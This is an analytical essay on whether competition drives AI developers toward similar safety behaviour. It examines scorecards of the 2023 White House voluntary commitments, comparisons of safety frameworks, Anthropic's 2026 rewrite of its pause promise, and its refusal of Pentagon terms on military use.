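The view that competition makes firms alike is much older than AI, and economists have measured how far it holds. Chad Syverson reviewed the evidence in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011). Within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one. The differences tend to last, so good and bad years don't fully explain them.

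Large productivity differences between plants are surprising if one expects competition to work as it does for wheat farmers. Every owner would like to get more from the same inputs, and for many plants the methods for doing so are in use nearby. If such large differences can persist under competition in something all firms want, then some differences can probably persist in things they value unequally, such as how long to test a product before selling it.

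Competition narrows the differences in productivity between firms. Syverson (2004) compared local markets across the United States for ready-mixed concrete, which is too heavy and perishable to travel far. Where demand was dense, so that customers could easily switch suppliers, productivity varied less and the least productive plants were more productive than their counterparts elsewhere. This is what we should expect if selection removes the weakest firms but leaves much variety among the rest.

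Profits vary within industries as well. Anita McGahan and Michael Porter, in *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?* (1997), analysed American public companies from 1981 to 1994, splitting each company into its lines of business. The individual business explained more of the variance in profitability (32%) than its industry did (19%). The parent company explained 4% and the year 2%, and the rest was unexplained. Industry mattered less in manufacturing and more in services, retail and transport.

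Neither study measured how firms behave, which limits what we can infer from them about AI developers. Two firms can follow the same policy and earn different profits because one has a better location. Managers of an unproductive plant may be trying to copy the best plants and failing, in which case the difference is one of skill, not values. Frontier developers could also be more alike than concrete plants or hotels, because they are few and depend on outside investment.

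The figures do provide a starting expectation. In most industries, firms in the same market remain different for years, and strong competition reduces the differences without removing them. Someone who says competition forces all AI developers to behave the same way is claiming that this industry is an exception, and should be able to name the feature that makes it one, such as developers having almost no lead over their rivals or investors who would withdraw at the first delay. Without such evidence, the better prediction is that pressure will change developers' behavior in the same direction but to different degrees.

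## Sixteen companies scored on the same promises

If competition moves developers in the same direction but to different degrees, companies that made the same promise should differ in how well they keep it. This can be tested because in 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on the safety and security of their AI models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July, and eight others followed in September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

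People who say AI companies don't keep voluntary promises usually have one or two notorious cases in mind. Comparing every signatory at the same time prevents cherry-picking. The promises are also worded almost identically, so a company can't look worse merely because it promised more.

### Turning a promise into a score

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes, and nothing if the documents fell short or the researchers found none. They used evidence published by the end of 2024, looked mainly at each company's flagship model, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

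Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the disagreements. Two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree 50% of the time, so the researchers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For example, companies had promised to protect children without saying how. Meta earned the point for that commitment by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

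The indicators also differ greatly in what they require. "Report capabilities" requires a company to publish documentation of what its flagship model can do. All sixteen companies earned this point, which is unsurprising because such documentation also advertises the model. Nvidia, for example, qualified with a technical report that listed benchmark results. "Insider threat detection program" requires a company to have a system for detecting staff who might steal or leak its models. Only Anthropic qualified, by mentioning such a program in its published security standard. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to its customers but did not earn the point because the researchers found no clear sign that it applied the service to its own AI.

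| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Help people recognise audio and images made by AI | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can and can't do, and how they did in safety tests | 64% |
| Societal risks | Study and reduce harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangers | 50% |
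| Red-teaming | Have people attack a model to find its dangers | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Apply AI to problems such as cancer, and teach people about it | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% |

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, and Apple came last with four, or 13%. The average score was about 52%. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, and only two earned the point for testing models against every danger the commitments listed.

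The figures vary a little between versions of the paper. Wang and colleagues report an overall average of 52% in the abstract of the published conference paper and 53% in the abstract of a revised version. In both abstracts, they say that eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights. But in the revised version's detailed tables, they give Palantir all three security points because, as far as they know, it doesn't develop frontier models. Counting those points leaves ten zeros and raises the average for security from 17% to 23%. In one place, they also list Anthropic and Microsoft at 83%, the same as OpenAI, although Anthropic's scores on the separate commitments add up to 80% and Microsoft's to 73%.

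Two effects of the scoring rules are much larger than these discrepancies. Nine companies had flagship models that produce no audio or images, so they could earn the four watermarking points automatically. If all nine got all four this way, leaving those points out would lower the overall average to about 48%. But the rules are too harsh on third-party reporting. The companies promised either to set up bounties (payments for finding flaws) for their AI systems or to add those systems to an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one scored 50% even though it had kept its promise. Five companies did only one and another three did both, so half of the sixteen kept the promise.

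The July commitments also covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then on the market. A signatory whose later models never exceeded that level could argue that it had not broken the commitments. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which leaves less room for this argument.

### What a company's silence shows

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. On the other seven, a company could score zero either because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. Salesforce had conducted 19 internal red-teaming exercises but earned no point for them because it had not shown that they covered the required risks. Wang and colleagues treat OpenAI's insider-threat programme as missing, but the article they cite, "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees",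 suggests that the company was at least building one.

How much a zero tells us depends on how likely a company that kept its promise would have been to publish proof. Let *q* be the share of companies that keep a promise, and *d* the chance that a company which keeps it says so in public. If companies that break the promise never publish proof of keeping it, the chance that a silent company has kept it is

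*q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*).

Suppose half of all companies keep the promise. If 90% of those say so, a silent company has only a 9% chance of being one of them. If 20% do, the chance is 44%, and its silence has told us almost nothing. (Both percentages are only illustrations.)

Bounties are close to the 90% case, since a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. The eight companies that scored zero on bounties probably had no programme that clearly covered their AI. Security is closer to the 20% case, because a company with excellent defences has good reason not to reveal them to attackers. Security therefore had the worst scores of any commitment, but a low score there is also the weakest evidence of a broken promise. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security, but reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others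 could probably say more without harm.

Disclosures can also hide breaches. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* recounted an OpenAI whistleblower's statement to the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before knowing whether the model was safe. According to the Post, OpenAI had rushed its internal tests into one week. OpenAI still earned full marks for red-teaming, partly because of what it had published about a later model, o1. Both accounts may be accurate, but the study's rules excluded the whistleblower's. The problem is worse in security, because a company whose model had been stolen would have strong reason to keep quiet, and its published policy would keep earning points.

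Even people reading about the same programme can disagree about what it covers. Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked developers' safety practices, told Transformer that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with covering such problems, citing its 2023 announcement of the programme. That announcement came before Stein-Perlman's complaint, so a later change of policy is unlikely to explain the difference.

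The companies can fairly object that the study lowers their scores for not publishing things they never promised to publish. Critics can answer that one stated purpose of the commitments was to earn the public's trust, and that a promise outsiders can't check does little to earn it. Both points seem right. The critics' point is a reason to demand more disclosure next time, but it doesn't show that a company broke a promise by not publishing.

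### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Later comparisons cover more recent conduct and different companies. One compares safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, scored twelve of these documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

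This study measured what companies promised to do, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that they had done it. A developer can ignore a demanding framework, or be careful in practice despite having written a vague one. Vague wording also makes a promise easier to keep. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and a company that has promised to consider a pause can keep that promise just by discussing one.

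Low scores were unsurprising, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of these commitments had already been put in writing by at least one developer, so it is hard to argue that competition makes any one of them impossible. No developer had tried to adopt all of them at once, though, so competition might still make that too expensive.

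All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. They differed most in governance, meaning who makes and who checks decisions about risk. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, three others scored 25%, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

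### Nine companies graded in 2026

The most recent broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark founded. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company in six areas. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode.

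| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems far more powerful than today's. According to the summary, no company exceeded a C−, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. Governance grades varied more, from B to F. The three companies that failed overall are American, Chinese and French, so nationality alone does not explain the differences.

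Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four received a lower overall grade, one a higher grade, and three the same. Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because it scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute also added two indicators in this edition, on safety incidents and military use.

Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published only the average of their grades, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a careful company that opposed the ban would lose credit. Another is whether the company took part in the institute's survey. But these are only two of 37 indicators, and both are in the information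 sharing section, so they can't explain why governance grades range from B to F.

Anthropic came first in both of these comparisons and second in the White House study. These results support each other less than they seem to, because all three studies relied heavily on what companies publish, which favours companies that document their work thoroughly. The index's four indicators for safety frameworks also have the same names as SaferAI's four groups of criteria. Despite Anthropic's high rank, the index's reviewers criticised its military work, and the Future of Life Institute listed it with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

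### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, had the six highest scores. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July also did better than those that signed in September, averaging 69% compared with 42.5%.

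These are largely the same fact, because six of the seven July signatories are the six members of the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early makes a company more compliant.

Part of the gap also comes from the scoring. Two indicators reward sharing information with other companies, and Wang and colleagues gave members these points largely because they belonged to the Forum. Without those two indicators, the gap shrinks from about 35 percentage points to about 32.

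The remaining gap has several possible causes besides membership. Members are mostly large or well-funded companies that can afford lawyers, security teams and long technical reports. They also build the kind of model the White House had in mind, whereas some of the promises hardly apply to a company like Palantir. And a company that already tested its models and published the results would have found it easy to sign early and to join. Wang and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind for the July signatories, because they think the commitments better suited those companies' existing business.

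A study that scored the same companies several times could help separate these explanations. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after the founders. If membership causes compliance, their scores should have risen faster after that than those of similar companies that didn't join. A single set of scores from the end of the year can't show whether they did.

### Why safety frameworks spread after 2023

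Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before governments and companies met in Seoul in May 2024. At that summit, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks of their own. By late 2025, twelve developers had published one. According to the race models, competitors may behave alike because they face the same pay-offs, but organisations can also become alike for reasons that have little to do with profit.

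The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three such routes in "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983). The first is coercion, in which governments or other powerful bodies press organisations to adopt a practice. The second is imitation, in which organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem successful. The third is professional norms, in which staff with similar training and contacts bring the same idea of good practice wherever they work. DiMaggio and Powell stressed that a practice can spread by any of these routes without making an organisation better at its work.

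Coercion fits the timing of the later frameworks. The Seoul promise was voluntary, but governments had asked for it and could pass laws if companies refused. The European Union and California have since made frameworks part of their binding rules, and the Future of Life Institute found five companies publishing or expanding theirs as the deadlines approached. Coercion explains the earliest frameworks less well, unless their writers were trying to shape or head off laws they expected. Gentle pressure also wasn't always enough. Z.ai signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, but two years later the institute found that it still had no published framework.

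The frameworks' shared gaps are some evidence of imitation, just as the same odd mistake in two exam papers suggests copying more than the same correct answer does. Most of the twelve frameworks concentrate on a few familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and have no real process for finding new ones. Later writers may have used earlier frameworks as templates. But companies could also have left these gaps independently, because unknown dangers are hard to plan for and vague limits suit any company that wants to keep its options open. Drafts and meeting records would be better evidence than the finished texts.

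Professional norms probably helped frameworks spread among companies with large safety teams, whose researchers know one another and often change employers. These norms don't explain xAI's framework well, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. According to the institute, nothing in xAI's procedures ties the decision to release a model to whether it has crossed a danger threshold. A company might well write such a framework to satisfy governments or resemble its rivals, without sharing the professional convictions behind the practice.

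The routes also lead to different predictions. Frameworks that exist because of coercion should follow the law closely and shrink if lawmakers repeal it. Those based on professional norms should last as long as the same kind of people write them. Imitation can spread a weaker standard as easily as a stronger one. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers' frameworks already measure risk relative to competitors, so one company's lower standard could become a reason for the others to lower theirs.

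### The claim these scores support

Most of these scores record what companies have documented or put in writing, so they aren't enough to support the claim that AI companies don't keep voluntary promises. Public reporting is an exception, because the promise was to publish and the researchers could observe whether companies did. By the end of 2024, Anthropic was the only one of the sixteen with all seven points for public reporting. Some others came close. OpenAI lost two points, one because it had listed forbidden uses of its models but not appropriate ones, and the other because its account of the models' limitations was incomplete. Apple earned one point out of seven.

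On the researchers' reading of the text, fifteen of the sixteen signatories had kept only part of the promise that outsiders could check most directly. That supports the characteristic claim that AI developers tend to keep vague, unenforced promises in part, though how much they keep varies greatly. The scores don't establish that incentives cause the pattern. All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, which helps sales, but half had no qualifying bounty programme, even though bounties are good publicity and help a company find its own mistakes.

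## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Scores taken at a single moment can show that companies keep their promises unevenly, but not why a company gives one up. Following one promise over time helps explain that. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training models that it couldn't adequately protect, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise. It published each version with its reasons for the changes, so this is a good case for testing the common claim that developers loosen their safety commitments when rivals don't match them.

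### The old wording and the new

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The wording was less direct than later headlines suggested. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

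Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, listed capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. One was significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. Another was doing the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model had such a capability before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would first use stopgaps, such as blocking certain answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its defences against theft met the required standard. Anthropic thought the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary".

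The pause therefore depended on what Anthropic's own models could do and how well it could protect them. Rivals' actions mattered only under a footnote to the rules on amending the policy. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

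Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and moved rivals from the footnote to the centre.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a delay | A model crosses a capability threshold before the required security is ready | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and its safety case falls short |
| Condition about rivals | None, apart from the footnote | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have one can show that they have contained catastrophic risk |
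| When the delay ends | When the safeguards are in place | When Anthropic's safety case is strong enough or, if it was ahead, when it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |

Anthropic's working test for a "highly capable" model was whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. That is close to the highest threshold for AI research in version 2.2. For less capable models, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections whatever its rivals did, but it no longer promised to pause.

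City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. But under the actual wording, which is in an appendix, Anthropic has no obligation to delay even if a careless rival is only close behind, or if Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are. Anthropic concedes in the same appendix that it often won't know which situation it is in.

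Readers noticed the gap, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By July, it had added to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix didn't cover. Any company is free to pause, so these statements describe Anthropic's intentions but don't oblige it to do anything.

Anthropic also added two kinds of document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which it sets public goals and grades its own progress, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". The second is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which it must assess the danger of its models and explain why it thinks their benefits justify that danger. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve any report that relies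 heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose the danger anyway. Outside experts must review reports on highly capable models if Anthropic removes important information from the public version.

Anthropic has met several of the roadmap goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one from February 2026, to build an internal method that would find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic judged that it had met this goal in October, almost three months early. Another goal was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is easier than getting results from them. Meeting such goals is evidence of diligence, but not of whether the company would stop, which is what the old promise was about.

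### Why Anthropic's retreat seems to prove so much

Tegmark called Anthropic the most striking case because its people had talked so much about safety. The political scientist Harry Eckstein described this kind of reasoning in 1975. A theory gains more support when its prediction comes true in a "least-likely case", where it was least expected to. If competition can make a company founded on safety concerns loosen its promise, it can presumably do the same to companies that cared less to begin with.

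Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose someone thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, pressure overrides conviction, so any developer has a 90% chance of loosening a costly promise. Under the second, conviction matters, so an ordinary developer has an 80% chance of loosening it and a safety-minded one only 30%. If an ordinary developer loosens its promise, confidence in the first hypothesis should rise only from 50% to 53%, because this was likely under both. It should rise to 75% if the developer is safety-minded, because the loosening was then three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

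The conclusion depends on the 30% figure, and there are good reasons to think it was higher for Anthropic. A company that makes more promises is more likely to break at least one. If a developer has a 10% chance of dropping any given promise, and the chances are independent, a developer that makes ten promises has a 65% chance of dropping at least one, even though it is no less faithful than a developer that makes only one.

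Anthropic's strategy also gives it an unusual reason to avoid falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that careful developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do safety research. A company that believes this has both a mission-based and a commercial reason to abandon a unilateral pause. A university laboratory would have neither. If Anthropic's chance of giving way was really 70%, its retreat should raise confidence in the first hypothesis only to 56%.

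The case doesn't directly support the claim that no company could have resisted the pressure to keep going. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. But Anthropic changed its rules before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, so nobody found out how much pausing would have hurt it. Later that year it postponed training its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so it evidently thought it could withstand a short delay.

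### Looking for the cause in the documents

A case can reveal more about causes than a simple count can, if there are records from before and after the decision. In a method political scientists call process tracing, researchers work out which records would exist if each possible explanation were true, then look for them. Records that only one explanation predicts are the most useful. Three explanations of Anthropic's decision predict different records.

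- If competition was the reason, the new rules should be loosest where strict ones would cost Anthropic ground to its rivals, and stricter where they wouldn't.
- If the old policy had proved unworkable, earlier records should show trouble applying it, and Anthropic should have dropped the unworkable parts regardless of what rivals did.
- If Anthropic had lost hope of regulation that would make others match it, earlier documents should show it counting on governments, and the new policy should become strict again if they acted.

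Anthropic itself attributes the change to competition. Version 3.0 of its policy cites a "collective action problem", meaning that each developer's restraint does little good unless others join in. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, because blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting to wanting the revenue or having written a bad policy. The terms of the new promise are better evidence. Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, but is released from the promise when its lead disappears. This is what we'd expect if competition caused the change. We wouldn't expect it if the problem were that the old procedure couldn't be carried out, since being ahead wouldn't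 make the procedure any easier.

However, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen". In the post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) even counted its influence on rivals as a success, because others had also adopted frameworks and some had built similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic loosened its promise because it expected rivals not to match the harder safeguards still to come, so the common claim is accurate here only if it includes such expectations.

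There is also evidence that the old policy was hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic gave these explanations alongside the new policy, when it had a decision to defend. More convincing evidence comes from 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, when Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than the company would like.

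Anthropic had also loosened parts of the policy before, each time for reasons unrelated to rivals. After it completed a set of 2024 tests three days late, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, it narrowed the range of insiders that its next security standard had to stop, saying that the threats in question didn't justify the wider protection, and it applied that standard for the first time the same month. These changes were much smaller than the one in 2026, but they show that developers can loosen commitments for reasons that have little to do with competitors.

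Unworkability explains only part of the rewrite. Anthropic says it put the stronger safeguards in place in 2025 at a reasonable cost, and applied them even when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It complains that the ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade others to act. The higher levels were a more serious problem. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that the strongest standard of protection against theft is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher standards more loosely, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

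Anthropic recalls having hoped in 2023 that governments would be ready to help by the time its models became much more dangerous. The 2025 footnote, in which Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation, supports this recollection. By 2026, Anthropic was describing an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which talk of safety had made little progress in Washington. California, New York and the European Union had introduced rules requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, but publishing a framework is much less demanding than matching the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for itself.

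Competition and lost hope of regulation are parts of the same explanation, because Anthropic wanted regulation largely to bind its competitors. Together they explain the second rule on delays, under which Anthropic would have to match its relevant rivals before going ahead if all of them could show that they had contained catastrophic risk. In that case, a delay would no longer risk putting Anthropic behind a careless rival.

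Anthropic's critics mostly agree that it withdrew the promise because of competition, but they disagree about what the company was protecting. City AM described a dominant company pushing safety aside to stay competitive, whereas Anthropic says it needs to stay at the frontier to do safety research and influence others. The lead condition serves both purposes equally well, so the documents can't show which one motivated the company. Decisions that cost Anthropic money would be better evidence, but that record may be mixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

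On the day that Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defence secretary gave it until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. This ultimatum is unlikely to have caused the rewrite. Anthropic's archive dates the roadmap goal on weapons filters to 19 February, so the company was already writing parts of the new system five days before the ultimatum. Its limits on military use were also in a separate policy. However, the dispute with the defence department had begun before the ultimatum, so the dates don't rule out that the dispute had some influence.

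The change most plausibly had two causes. Anthropic gave up fixed thresholds and lists of safeguards because of practical difficulties. It made its promise to delay depend on having a lead because it expected rivals to go ahead without similar safeguards and expected no government to stop them.

### What other developers wrote about their rivals

Google DeepMind made its promises depend on competitors before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. A year later, Anthropic similarly separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

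Meta's framework of the same month also depended on rivals, though less obviously. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if it couldn't reduce the risk. Once a competitor's model can enable the same outcome, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely. A competitor's careless release can therefore lift Meta's obligation, even though Meta never promised to copy anyone.

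In April 2025, OpenAI added an explicit clause allowing it to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm the release, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. xAI published a full framework in August 2025, but it had no rule tying releases to danger thresholds, so xAI had little to relax if a rival released such a system.

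In these clauses, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all avoided promising burdensome precautions that would apply regardless of what others did. But the promises differ a good deal in strength, most clearly when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place in that case, because its clause requires it to confirm a rival's release before lowering them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no obligation to delay when it lacks that knowledge. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't specify what happens in this situation.

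Three competitors had adopted their clauses ten to twelve months before Anthropic's rewrite, which fits the claim that developers loosen their promises when rivals do. It also fits imitation, or separate responses to the same market. Anthropic already had its own clause in the footnote by May 2025, which makes it harder to say who was following whom.

### Weaker, or only more candid?

Defenders of a conditional promise can say that it is more honest. If a careless rival had caught up with Anthropic under the old policy, the company might well have used its footnote or rewritten the rules, as the board was entitled to do. Outsiders would have been relying on a promise that would not have held. Now they know in advance that Anthropic might not pause, and legislators know not to count on voluntary restraint.

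Semafor reported that one of Anthropic's board members defended the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them. The story can equally support a binding safety promise, which a company makes because it expects to be tempted later. A promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep can't protect the company from its own later judgement. The old promise wasn't fully binding either, but to break it, Anthropic would have had to retreat publicly at the moment of danger. It has now made that retreat early, when no pause was at stake.

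A convincing promise can also slow rivals down, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Anthropic's new wording is more like an offer to be as careful as everyone else, which fails if even one rival refuses. If each of five rivals had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* described another of Anthropic's pledges, which applied only if every rival did the same, as one that "never has to be kept". That description would be too harsh for version 3.0, because Anthropic also promised to delay when clearly ahead, even if its rivals were careless.

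Anthropic states the condition about rivals more openly in the new promise, but the promise is weaker because Anthropic reversed the default. Before, it had to pause unless it could point to a rival endangering the world, and now it may continue unless it has clear evidence about its rivals. Anthropic could have been open about the condition without reversing the default. OpenAI's clause is just as open about competitors and still puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to loosen its safeguards.

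## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In the same week that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it refused to lift two restrictions on military use of its models, although the US government had threatened to punish it. A single developer that refused under real pressure and survived is enough to refute the claim, which people sometimes make, that no AI developer could refuse such a powerful customer.

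### What the Pentagon asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a policy that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats as undisputed that Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the ban. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

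That autumn, the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, might one day be vital to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so a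 promise to obey the law would not have met his concern.

The department denied wanting either use. According to DW, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. So the two sides were mainly arguing about who should set the limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the best case for the department. Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. One of the department's negotiators said Anthropic had expected officials to call in real time for permission to make an exception, which would be impractical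 during a battle.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused two days later, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

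### The penalties and the lawsuits

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. The next day, the department's negotiator emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Both sides evidently still wanted a deal, though Anthropic wanted to keep its two restrictions.

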